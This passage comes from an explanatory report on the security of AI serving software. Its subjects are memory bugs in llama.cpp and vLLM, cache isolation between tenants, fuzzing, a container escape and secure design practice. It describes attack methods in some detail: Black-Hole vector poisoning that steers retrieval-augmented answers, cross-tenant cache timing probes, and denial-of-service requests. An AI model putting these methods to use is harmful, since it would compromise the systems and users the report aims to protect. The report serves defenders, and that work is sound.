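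One flaw found in this way, CVE-2026-43631, is in llama.cpp's server. To free memory, an optional setting unloads the model after a period without requests. When a request arrives, a worker thread checks that the model is loaded, releases the lock and starts reading the request. If the main thread marks the server as idle at that moment, it unloads the model, and the worker then tries to split the text into tokens with a vocabulary that no longer exists. NVD's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail* covers the same mistake in six other web addresses, whose handlers bypass the queue for ordinary requests.

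The researchers confirmed the error with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that checks every memory access and reports where the program released the memory. In about one attempt in 100, they also placed their own data in the released memory. To run code on the server, they would still have needed to get around address randomisation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* points out that an attacker would have to act within a narrow window of time. Only servers with the unloading feature turned on are at risk, and an operator can remove the risk by turning the feature off.

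Four of the ten flaws are in a sample program that connects Android apps to llama.cpp. In the most serious demonstration, one thread released the model's working memory while another was running a speed test, and the researchers used this to run code inside an app. The sample had a lock that didn't cover this case. The other three flaws are simpler. The sample reserved memory with a C function but released it with a C++ operator that expects a different kind of record (NVD's *CVE-2026-43622 Detail*), miscalculated the size of a buffer (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026)), and crashed if a damaged model file failed to load (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026)). llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, but dozens of projects had already copied it, and those copies keep the flaws until somebody updates them.

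The remaining four are in the engine itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-43627 Detail* describes a multiplication that can wrap around when the engine reserves memory for a batch of text. A similar error affects a subtraction in the code that discourages a model from repeating itself. The last two concern saved conversations, which the server can write to disk and later restore. A doctored file can make the server write past a buffer, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) scores 9.2, or copy memory addresses into its logs, which OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* scores 6.3. Both attacks require permission to write to the folder of saved conversations, so the flaw scored 9.2 is much less alarming than the RPC server flaw with a similar score. Five of the ten, including both server flaws, had no fix when Tokarev and Itach checked on 1 June 2026.

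Rust would have prevented most of these errors from corrupting memory. In the server, for instance, Rust's compiler would require the threads either to lock the vocabulary while using it or to share it through a counter that keeps it in memory until the last thread has finished. The crash after a failed load could still happen, because Rust also lets programmers make a program stop when a value is missing.

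### What Google's Android figures show

The best evidence for safer languages comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google began writing new low-level parts of Android in Rust instead of C++. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to ThreatDown. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, Google reported in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

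The number of memory errors also fell, so the drop in their share isn't simply the result of other flaws becoming more common. Android had 223 memory errors in 2019 and 85 in 2022. By 2024 there were fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Vander Stoep also compares the rate of memory vulnerabilities in Rust with the rate in C and C++. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison is rough, because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw and researchers have had far longer to examine the older code. But even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 memory vulnerabilities in its Rust code, the rate would be 20 per million lines, still about 50 times lower than for C and C++.

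About 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, and the one near miss, a buffer overflow in an image decoder, came from such code. Rust still applies many of its checks in these blocks, and reviewers know that the blocks need special attention. For example, searching Ollama's Go code for "unsafe" would have led a reviewer straight to the flaw that Cyera found, whereas in a C++ program any line that uses a pointer might contain such a flaw.

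Using Rust did not slow Google's developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may choose Rust for tasks that suit it. Google also pays for training that a volunteer project may not be able to offer.

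### Where a safer language would not help

GPU code is the biggest technical obstacle. GPU kernels, small programs that thousands of GPU threads run at once, are usually written in languages such as CUDA, an extension of C++. In *AI Security at Scale*, Keys and Yuen traced how numbers in model files become buffer sizes and memory addresses in the kernels and C++ code of vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and other programs. Two numbers in a file can each be valid alone but contradict each other. In GPTQModel, a tool for compressing models, values from a file led to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU.

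Reading the file with a Rust program would not by itself prevent this, since the file is well formed and the error occurs later, in the kernel. The program has to compare the numbers with one another before it starts the kernel, for example by checking that every index into a table is smaller than the table's size. Checking them once per model takes almost no time. Checking every access inside the kernel would be safer but could slow down the calculations people buy GPUs to run.

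Servers written in safe languages often still call C++ libraries, as Ollama does. Replacing those libraries would be expensive. llama.cpp, for example, supports many model designs and kinds of hardware, and its developers would have to reproduce all of that while the existing version kept changing. A rewrite can also introduce new logic errors. Google mostly avoided the expense of rewriting by using Rust for new code and leaving much of the old code in place.

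A project can also replace only its most exposed parts. Chromium, Google's browser project, has replaced its readers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions. llama.cpp's reader for model files is a good candidate for replacement because it is a small part of the program, it reads files from strangers, and researchers keep finding errors in it. The latest list of errors, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), includes a missing upper limit on a value that determines where the reader looks for data. The advisory also covers flaws in a separate reader written in Python, which is already memory-safe, so a safe language would not have prevented all of these flaws.

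Many of the worst flaws in this software are not memory errors. The pickle flaws and Chroma's misplaced login check are in Python code. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe two more examples in Ollama's Go code, and Go's memory protection worked correctly in both. Ollama leaked access tokens, as mentioned earlier, when a server redirected it to another address. It also read replies from model registries without limiting their length, so a small compressed reply could expand until the machine ran out of memory.

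### Fuzzing, hardening and sandboxes

Developers who keep their C++ code can still find or contain many memory errors. One way is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records any that make it crash. FuzzingLabs found the `strcpy` flaw in Ollama by fuzzing model files. Fuzzing works best with AddressSanitizer, which makes a program fail visibly when it writes slightly outside a buffer, an error that might not otherwise crash it. AddressSanitizer slows programs too much for everyday use, but speed matters less in testing.

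Fuzzing suits file readers well, because a test needs only a file and takes a fraction of a second. It is much less likely to find the flaw in llama.cpp's unloading feature, which appears only when two things happen at once. Random changes to a Lua script mostly produce scripts that the interpreter rejects immediately, so finding the Redis flaw would take a fuzzer built to generate valid Lua. Triton's access-control fault wouldn't look like a failure, because the server accepted the private region's name and kept running normally. Developers also have to keep fuzzing as the code changes, because a clean result applies only to the version they tested.

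Hardening makes the remaining errors more difficult to exploit. If a compiler can work out the size of the destination, it can often replace `strcpy` with a version that stops the program when the text doesn't fit. This replacement could have turned Ollama's overflow into a crash. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large buffers with areas that no code may access, and Vander Stoep credits Scudo with making the flaw in the image decoder impossible to exploit.

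An attacker may be able to get around these protections. Address randomisation helps little when llama.cpp's RPC server reveals its memory addresses, and Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found that Triton could also reveal addresses when it loaded a malicious PyTorch model. Hardening also doesn't stop a valid request from reaching the wrong data. Vander Stoep argues that the older combination of testing, hardening and sandboxing slowed software considerably and took a lot of developers' time "while still providing insufficient assurance". Vander Stoep is arguing for Rust, but the repeated errors in llama.cpp's file reader support the point.

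A sandbox limits what an attacker can gain from errors that remain in a program. The isolated process suggested earlier for models that need their own code is one example, and a server can run its file reader in the same way. An attacker who takes control of the reader can then access little beyond the malicious file. Sandboxing also limits the damage from flaws in logic, which hardening can't do. Redis's restricted environment for Lua scripts was weaker because the scripts ran inside the Redis process, so one memory error was enough to escape.

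Sandboxing need not be slow for model files, because the weights can take up many gigabytes but the reader has to interpret only the short description at the start of the file. The reader can send the server a list of names, dimensions and positions, and the server can load the weights directly. The server still has to check that list against the file's real size. Otherwise an attacker who controls the reader could send false dimensions, and the server would have the same flaw as Ollama's engine, which trusted the Go layer.

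## Can several users safely share one server?

A sandbox protects a machine from the program inside it, but it doesn't protect that program's users from one another. Colleagues who are allowed to read the same documents can usually share an inference server safely enough if the server limits how much of its capacity each person can use. Customers who don't trust one another need stronger separation, because one mistake in how the server divides its memory or processing time can affect everyone on it.

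### Why sharing saves money

To generate one token, a server has to read all of a model's weights from GPU memory. That is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. If 32 users are waiting, the server can use batching to add one token to each of their answers while reading the weights once instead of 32 times. Servers such as vLLM let requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so a short answer does not have to wait for a long one to finish.

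The KV cache saves computing time but uses a lot of memory. Take a model of this size with 80 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes a number. Its cache needs

80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

Suppose the leave assistant puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question. The cache for those tokens takes up about 655 megabytes, so the server would need 33 gigabytes to store a separate copy for each of 50 simultaneous users. With prefix sharing, the server computes and stores one copy, and all 50 requests read it. This works only for text at the start of a prompt, because each token's cached results depend on everything before it.

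### How a shared cache can go wrong

vLLM divides the cache into blocks of, by default, 16 tokens. It labels each full block with a hash computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokensᵢ)

If a new prompt produces the same hash, vLLM treats the text up to that point as identical and reuses the block. Two different texts with the same hash (a collision) would make the model continue from somebody else's prompt. vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but not designed to resist attackers. russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, pointed out that Python 3.12 made one of the inputs a predictable constant, so an attacker could more easily search for collisions. vLLM's developers merged russellb's fix in February 2025. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes collisions practically impossible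 to find, but takes a little longer to compute.

The server must also track which blocks are free. A finished request's blocks count as free, but they keep their contents in case another prompt starts the same way. AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, describes a bug that can occur when vLLM schedules several waiting requests in one step. One request finds a cached block it can reuse, but another request takes the block as free space and overwrites it before the first can claim it. The first request then continues from the wrong data. The proposed fix was an open pull request to vLLM's developers.

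Operators can turn prefix sharing off. According to an answer on vLLM's forum, *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, each request's cache is then used only for that request. But the server still reuses physical memory, so code that reads beyond a request's own entries could read data left by an earlier request.

Even a cache without bugs can leak information through response times. The server replies sooner when it has already cached the start of a prompt, so a user can send a guessed text, time the reply and perhaps learn whether somebody else sent it recently. Adding a secret value for each tenant to the hash prevents this, because tenants then never share cached blocks. vLLM supports such a value, called a cache salt, and a gateway can add it to every request. However, tenants then lose the savings from sharing blocks with one another.

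### How GRIEF tests a shared server

Ordinary tests send one request at a time, so they rarely find faults that depend on how requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built to look for such faults. GRIEF sends valid requests rather than the malformed data most fuzzers use. It sends them in a timed sequence, called a trace, which specifies when each request arrives, how long its prompt is and whether the client cancels or disconnects. GRIEF then changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two traces. For instance, it can combine a trace that fills the cache with one that puts the server under heavy load. It uses measurements such as delays and cache use to decide which traces to develop further.

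The difficulty is recognising a fault, because a language model's answer can change for harmless reasons. Computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. GRIEF therefore replays suspicious traces with random choice turned off and finds the first token that differs from the original answer. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the replay gives to the two tokens:

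Δ = log P(new token) − log P(old token)

If the replay gives the new token a probability of 41% and the old one 40%, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could explain the change. If the probabilities are 98% and 0.1%, Δ is about 6.9, and rounding is unlikely to explain it. GRIEF dismisses a case if Δ is below a set tolerance and the old token is still among the most likely candidates. It can also track cache blocks, for example to check whether one reappears under the wrong hash. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs.

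Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model with half a billion weights so that they could test many traces. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten and two received CVEs. Their table of results, however, adds up to 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
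| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

### Can another user's request change an answer?

To test the most worrying type of failure, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside a normal request and ten times beside a request designed to trigger the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Beside the triggering request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time. The answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

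In a less clear example, the model worked out the correct answer, 20, then produced text questioning that answer until it reached the length limit. The grading program took the last number in the text, 40, as the result. The other request had disrupted the response, but the model never gave 40 as its final answer.

The evidence in these cases supports the conclusion that one user's request can make another user's answer wrong, but not that the answer can reveal what the first user wrote. The study describes the cases as contamination from another user's request, and says that some of the corrupted answers contain a value copied from that request. But when the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with two quite different texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical down to the last bit. If the other user's data had leaked into the answers, changing that data should have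 changed them.

Even the cause of this flaw is disputed. The proposed patch made vLLM clear recycled cache blocks for more types of model, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the public record of the flaw, was updated in August to say that the patch did not work. It quotes an outside explanation that attributes the problem to harmless rounding, because vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and different groupings can use different GPU code. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed in late October. Operators who rely on SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* may think they are protected, because it presents the failed patch as the solution.

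Rounding would explain why the text of the triggering request made no difference, since grouping depends on the lengths and timing of requests, not their words. Answers stayed correct alongside a normal request, which is evidence against rounding, but that request may have led the server to group requests differently, so the comparison doesn't rule rounding out. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which is meant to keep results the same however the server groups requests.

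parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, cites a report of a similar problem, with up to seven different answers in 20 runs of the same requests. Neither the batch-invariant setting nor turning off prefix sharing helped. parasol-aser proposed clearing leftover entries in the table that lists each request's cache blocks. This may be a different fault from the one GRIEF found, but it makes it harder to dismiss all such reports as rounding errors.

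### Stalls and crashes

GRIEF's evidence on slowdowns is much stronger. Eight ordinary clients used a vLLM server while a ninth repeatedly sent one unusual but valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the ordinary clients waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for their first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The rest received nothing until the attack stopped, when waiting times returned to normal. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold delay, but their medians imply about 1,550-fold.

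The attacker's request created extra work for the computer's main processor, and the operating system kept interrupting the loop that drives the GPU for everybody. The GPU sat idle during these interruptions, so the ordinary clients were not simply queuing behind a slow request. vLLM's scheduler could not share time fairly because it runs in the same loop. The tiny model may have exaggerated the ratio, since its normal waiting time is short, but a stall of most of an hour would be serious with any model. The server could limit the request options that cause the extra work, or do that work in a separate process.

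The crash involved adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one customer or task. A server can keep one copy of a large model and apply a different adapter to each request. GRIEF took about two minutes to find a trace of 53 events that stopped an SGLang server. The trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for several adapters and a burst of requests for one of them. SGLang could handle each condition on its own, but the combination made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set actually loaded, and a check then stopped the whole process.

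That check ran some time after the requests that caused the problem, so the server's log showed normal activity until the crash. GRIEF had saved the whole trace, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. A safer scheduler would compare its list with the loaded adapters before forming each batch and delay or refuse any request that doesn't fit.

A flaw in vLLM had a similar effect. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* concerns speculative decoding, a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses. A crafted set of requests could make vLLM produce a token outside the model's vocabulary. This crashed the worker process and cut off every client until the process restarted.

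### Limits on memory and work

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable without necessarily breaking into it. Inference servers are easy targets because some requests take far more resources to process than to send. *Decompression Bomb* (nchika, 2026) describes a 10.3-kilobyte image file that contains 16,383 × 16,383 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, a program needs 805 megabytes to hold the image. Pillow, a widely used Python library for images, warns when an image exceeds a set number of pixels and refuses to open one with more than twice that number.

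vLLM's code for a family of models called Nemotron-VL changed this limit for the whole process. According to Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, the change let anyone exhaust the server's memory with crafted input and no login. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, has a severity score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 through 0.24. Code for one model should not be able to weaken a protection for everything else in the process. It could instead check an image's dimensions, which are at the start of the file, before opening the rest.

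Other flaws in vLLM arose because a limit was applied too late or didn't cover every route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes a 25-megabyte limit on audio files that vLLM checked only after reading the whole file into memory. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), a limit of 32 video frames applied to one way of sending a video but not to another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) reports that a single request could contain an unlimited number of prompts. A gateway that counts only requests would not detect this, so it needs to count tokens or prompts as well.

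Limits also have to cover data that the server fetches. In CVE-2024-12886, mentioned earlier, Ollama set no limit on how much it read from a registry's reply, so the danger came from a machine that Ollama itself had contacted. The fix is to stop reading after a fixed number of unpacked bytes. Limiting the compressed size is not enough, because a gzip-compressed reply can become about a thousand times larger when unpacked.

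LMDeploy still had a flaw of this kind in November 2026. OffSeq describes how strangers could exhaust the server's memory through a web address used to prepare connections between machines. The affected versions include 0.16.0, the release in which its developers replaced pickle with JSON.

Limits per user matter as much as limits per request. A server that allows 100 requests at once can still shut out everyone else if one user sends all 100. Each user needs a maximum share of the cache and the queue, and the server should refuse excess requests early, before allocating memory for them.

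### Where a vector database checks the tenant

Many vector databases keep several tenants' documents in one index, because a separate index for each tenant takes more memory and administration. The database then has to restrict each search to the right tenant's documents, which it can do before, during or after looking for the nearest neighbours.

The simplest method is to find the ten nearest vectors in the whole index, then remove those that belong to other tenants. If 100 tenants have equally large collections on similar subjects, a search returns an average of 0.1 results, and about 90% of searches return nothing (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). To return ten results on average, the database would need to fetch about 1,000 candidates. pgvector's approximate indexes also filter after the search. With the default of 40 candidates, a tenant who owns a tenth of the rows gets about four results. Newer versions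 of pgvector can keep searching until they have enough results.

Checking permissions after the search also weakens security. If a search for "planned redundancies" returns fewer results than usual, the user can infer that other tenants have documents on the subject. If the application does the checking, the database has already sent it other tenants' texts, so one forgotten line of code can show them to the wrong person.

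Checking first avoids both problems. The database selects the tenant's vectors and compares the query only with those. This gives exact results and works well for small collections, but becomes slow when a tenant has millions of vectors. Large databases therefore use an index, often a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, and search by following the links. If the database ignores other tenants' vectors, the tenant's own vectors may no longer be connected, and the search can miss good matches. The database can instead pass through other tenants' vectors without returning them. Qdrant also adds links between vectors that share a property such as the tenant's name.

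A separate index for each tenant isolates tenants most clearly, because each index holds only one tenant's vectors. It suits a few large tenants better than thousands of small ones. Every design fails if the tenant's name comes from an untrusted source. The database should take the name from the login, never from a field the client fills in, and apply it to every kind of request. In Chroma, looking up a collection by its identifier skipped the tenant filter, a flaw that would undermine separate indexes as badly as a shared one.

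### Vectors that match almost everything

Someone who can add vectors to a collection can also spoil other people's searches in it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Black-Hole attack, in which an attacker places vectors at the centre of the stored ones, where they become the nearest match for a great many searches.

It works because of how distances behave in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Let m be the total variance of n independently drawn vectors. The average squared distance between two of them is 2m, but the average squared distance from one of them to their centre is only

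(1 − 1/n) × m

In a large collection, two vectors are therefore typically √2 (about 1.4) times as far from each other as from the centre. This hardly matters in two dimensions, because distances vary widely and most points have some close neighbour. In hundreds of dimensions, distances vary much less, so the centre can be closer to a vector than any of its neighbours is. Real documents hardly ever have embeddings near the centre, so few are as close to the other vectors as a malicious vector placed there would be.

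Real collections cover many subjects, and a single centre doesn't suit them all. When malicious vectors were placed only at the overall centre, they made up about 30% of the top ten results. The researchers therefore divided each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put malicious vectors at the centre of each.

They tested the attack on three large sets of documents with three embedding models. Using exact search, at least one malicious vector appeared in the top ten results for 90% to 94% of questions on HotpotQA, 70% to 80% on Natural Questions and 46% to 72% on MS MARCO. The attack also made a system that answers questions from retrieved documents less accurate, lowering its F1 score on HotpotQA from 51.8 to 37.0.

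The inserted vectors made up about 1% of each collection, which the study describes as a small number. But for MS MARCO, which has about nine million documents, that is roughly 90,000 vectors. Inserting that many unnoticed would be much harder in a database that limits how much each user can add.

The attack also assumes some access, and Li and colleagues test four levels of it:

| What the attacker can do | Result |
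|---|---|
| Read all stored vectors and add new ones | 46% to 94% of questions affected, using exact search |
| Read a tenth of the vectors and add new ones | 19% to 62% of top-ten results malicious |
| Add vectors, knowing only which embedding model the target uses | More than 30% of top-ten results malicious on 10 of 14 datasets |
| Publish a poisoned set of ready-made embeddings | 94% to 99% of questions affected, if the victim loads that set |

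An attacker who can't read the database can sometimes get more malicious vectors into search results than one who can read all of it. The attacker without read access collects questions from public datasets and places malicious vectors among their embeddings. Users' questions resemble other questions more than they resemble documents, so these vectors end up closer to users' queries. On HotpotQA, 93% of the top ten results were malicious under this attack, compared with 77% for the attacker who could read the whole database.

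This difference also undermines a promising defence. The researchers used a sample of stored vectors as test questions and removed any vector that appeared in the results unusually often. This cut the malicious share on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% against the attacker with full access, but only from 93% to 92% against the attacker who used public questions. Adjusting all the vectors to weaken the pull of the centre worked against the full-access attack, but the best method also lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the correct results.

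Proper tenant separation would stop one customer's malicious vectors from appearing in another's searches, but it would not protect a collection to which a whole staff can add documents. For such a collection, the database's operator could accept only text and compute the embeddings on the server. This would probably make the attack harder, because the tested version inserts chosen vectors directly, and an attacker would instead have to write text whose embedding lands at a cluster's centre. Recomputing the embeddings also removes malicious vectors already in the collection, though Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often.

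### How a container escaped through NVIDIA's toolkit

Separation inside a program matters less if each tenant runs their own copy in a container. But isolation then depends on the container, and CVE-2025-23266, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw behind Wiz's contest win, let an attacker escape from it.

A container can't set up its own access to the GPU, because that requires control of the host. The toolkit therefore starts a helper program on the host with full administrative privileges while the container is being prepared. The helper inherited environment variables set by whoever built the container. One such variable tells Linux to load an extra library into each program it starts. Because the helper was running in the container's own folder, Linux loaded a library that the attacker had put there, and the attacker's code ran with full control of the host.

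The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to start their own container on the host, which many AI cloud services allow every customer to do. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't exploit the flaw. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Most of the toolkit is written in Go, but Go's memory safety didn't prevent the attack, because Linux handled the variable as designed. A privileged helper should start with an empty environment and receive from the host only the few values it needs.

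### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper can expose every tenant. Each virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, a smaller program that divides the physical machine between virtual machines.

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate users. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read about 127 gigabytes of a cloud server's memory from inside their own virtual machine. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. On their own machine, the researchers also changed the host kernel's memory. The cause was a use-after-free in KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. The attack worked only on AMD processors with nested virtualization,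 which lets a virtual machine run another virtual machine, and many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had not enabled it. A security fix introduced the bug in 2022, and it stayed in the kernel for almost four years.

| Separation | What tenants still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Kernel, GPU driver and privileged helpers | Low: they start quickly and need little extra memory |
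| Virtual machines | Hypervisor and physical machine | Moderate: each needs its own operating system and usually a whole GPU or a fixed part of one |
| Separate hardware | Network and management systems | High: machines stand idle when their tenant is inactive |

For AI, the main drawback of stronger separation is usually that it needs more GPUs. Suppose ten departments each use a 70-billion-weight model 5% of the time. One shared server would be busy about half the time and hold one copy of the weights. Ten separate servers would each be busy 5% of the time and together hold ten copies, totalling 1.4 terabytes. Some GPUs can be split into parts with their own memory, which reduces this waste for models small enough to fit in one part.

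None of these barriers separates users who send requests to the same inference server. A virtual machine around a shared vLLM process protects the host, but everyone inside still depends on the same cache and scheduler. To separate two tenants, the operator has to give each their own server process and put the barrier between the processes. (Confidential computing, which encrypts a running machine's memory, mainly protects tenants from whoever operates the host.)

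A shared server is a reasonable compromise for departments of one company if each department has its own cache salt and resource limit. A cloud provider that lets unrelated customers run their own code should give each customer a separate virtual machine, because an attacker needs only one flaw in the shared kernel or GPU tools to escape from a container. Separate hardware makes sense for a customer, such as a hospital or a defence ministry, whose data would justify paying for idle GPUs.

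## What would building this software securely involve?

Most of the flaws described so far have well-understood fixes, and a team starting from scratch can build in many of these fixes before anyone depends on the product. Suppose a small team is writing a service like the leave assistant, in which each department of a company uploads its own documents and asks questions about them. The service has four parts. An upload interface receives documents and questions from a web browser, and an embedding worker extracts the text, cuts it into passages and computes their embeddings. The other two are a vector index and an inference server. The team plans to publish the service as open source, so strangers will install it and may never change the default settings.

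### A threat model for a small service

The team can begin its threat model by listing everything that crosses a trust boundary:

| Who can send what | Which part reads it | What the company loses if that part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can reach the service: a web request, before logging in | Upload interface | All departments' documents, and the keys to the other parts |
| An employee: a document | Embedding worker | Other documents in the worker's memory, and any keys it holds |
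| An employee: a question | Vector index, then inference server | Other departments' passages and prompts, or the service for everyone |
| The publisher of a model: a folder of files | Embedding worker and inference server | Everything those programs can reach |
| Any machine on the internal network: a message to an internal port | Embedding worker, vector index or inference server | The contents of that part, and perhaps control of its machine |
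| The publisher of a library: a new version | Every part that uses the library, and the team's own build machines | Every password and key on those machines |

Developers easily forget some of these senders, especially machines on the internal network and model publishers. For each sender in the table, the team has to decide what the receiving part must check before it acts.

### Seven design decisions

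The upload interface checks identity before it parses anything else. A web request's address and headers arrive before its body, so the team puts the department's name in the address and the login token in a header. The interface can then refuse a request without opening the document. Checking identity first would have prevented CVE-2026-45829, in which Chroma loaded a model before checking the login.

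All messages between the parts use data-only formats. The interface sends the worker a JSON object with a fixed set of fields, and the worker returns exactly 1,024 numbers per passage. The receiver rejects unknown fields, lists of the wrong length and values such as NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Data-only formats would have prevented the pickle flaws in SGLang, but they don't make the documents safe, because PDF is a complicated format and the programs that read it are large. The team therefore has to assume that a malicious document will one day take over its PDF reader.

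The service uses only two approved models, one for embeddings and one for answers, and a configuration file on the server gives the full hash of each. Web requests cannot specify a model. This restriction would have prevented CVE-2026-45833, which let a logged-in Chroma user run code by changing a collection. Users lose little, since letting them choose any model would require several indexes anyway.

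A secure design loads models in an unprivileged worker process that holds no passwords or keys and can't reach the internet or open any other outgoing connection. A separate program, which only the operator can run, downloads the approved files, checks their hashes and puts them in a folder that the worker can read but not change. A memory error like the one in Ollama's model loader could still let an attacker take over the worker, but the attacker would find no credentials there and couldn't easily send anything out.

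But the worker handles every department's documents, so the team splits it in two. Text extraction runs in a new process for each upload, and that process can read only the uploaded document. The embedding process receives only plain text and keeps running between documents, because reloading the model for each one would take too long. An employee who takes over the extractor with a malicious PDF therefore gains access only to that PDF.

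Internal links require authentication. The vector index and the inference server each have their own key, which only the interface holds. The worker needs no key because it returns its embeddings to the interface, which stores them. If the index and server run on the same machine as the interface, they can use a local socket that the operating system opens only to the interface's account. On separate machines, each side of a connection would have to prove its identity with a certificate. Either method would have blocked unauthorized access to KTransformers' scheduler, which accepted messages from anyone. The drawback is that the interface holds every key, so the team should keep it small and move complicated work, such as reading PDFs, elsewhere.

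Quotas limit what each person can use. Suppose the interface stops reading a document at 20 megabytes, and the extractor stops after 20 million characters. With 2,000 characters per passage, one document produces up to 10,000 passages. At four bytes a number, their embeddings take up

10,000 × 1,024 × 4 ≈ 41 million bytes

or 41 megabytes, twice the size of the upload. An employee who uploaded a thousand such documents would add 41 gigabytes, so the team needs a limit per person as well as per document. The interface counts bytes while they arrive, which would have prevented vLLM's late check on the size of audio files. A cap of 10,000 passages per person would also hinder the Black-Hole attack on a collection of nine million documents, where the attacker inserted about 90,000 vectors. It would do nothing for a collection of 100,000 passages, in which 1% is only 1,000.

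Finally, the service prints an explanation and does not start if other machines could reach the address in its settings and no key exists. This check would have kept strangers from exploiting the Lua flaw on exposed Redis servers, because the operators would have had to set a password first.

Containers complicate this last rule. A program in a container usually has to listen on all of the container's interfaces, even if the operator makes it available only on the host machine. A strict refusal would break many harmless installations. The service can avoid this by creating a random key when it first starts and showing it to the operator. All its parts should also open their sockets through one shared function that applies the address setting, because SGLang's image component had such a setting but its code never used it.

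### What this design would miss

The seven decisions would not prevent every flaw described in the previous section. A quota on tokens or simultaneous requests would probably not have stopped the client that stalled vLLM in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, because the damage came from unusual options in valid requests. The decisions also would not have prevented CVE-2026-54234, the crash in vLLM's speculative decoding. Both faults are in vLLM itself, which the team installs but didn't write. The team can reduce the harm by letting employees set only a few request options and by restarting the server automatically after a crash.

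The design also can't verify that a document is true. An employee with permission to upload could add a false leave policy, and the assistant would quote it. The service can at least show who uploaded the source of each passage, so that colleagues can trace the mistake.

### NIST's framework and its AI companion

The seven decisions describe the product on the day the team designs it. To keep it secure as the code changes, the team also needs working habits. The best-known American description of them comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. Its Special Publication 800-218, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, arranges them in four groups:

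| Group | NIST's aim | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | People, processes and tools are ready for secure development | Name one person who can delay a release, and write down the seven decisions as rules |
| Protect the Software | Nobody can tamper with the code or releases | Restrict who can change code and publish releases, and sign each release |
| Produce Well-Secured Software | Releases contain few vulnerabilities | Maintain the threat model, review code, test it and choose safe defaults |
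| Respond to Vulnerabilities | Developers find the remaining flaws, fix them and prevent similar ones | Publish an address for reports, and search the code for other copies of each mistake |

The last task in the table is one that SGLang's developers needed when researchers kept finding pickle in new places.

NIST describes outcomes and leaves the methods to each developer. For instance, it recommends avoiding unsafe functions but does not name pickle. On the project's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, NIST states that it did not intend the framework as a checklist and that cost and feasibility should influence which practices a developer adopts. A team could therefore follow the framework in good faith and still choose a dangerous message format, unless its threat model included someone who could send messages to an internal port.

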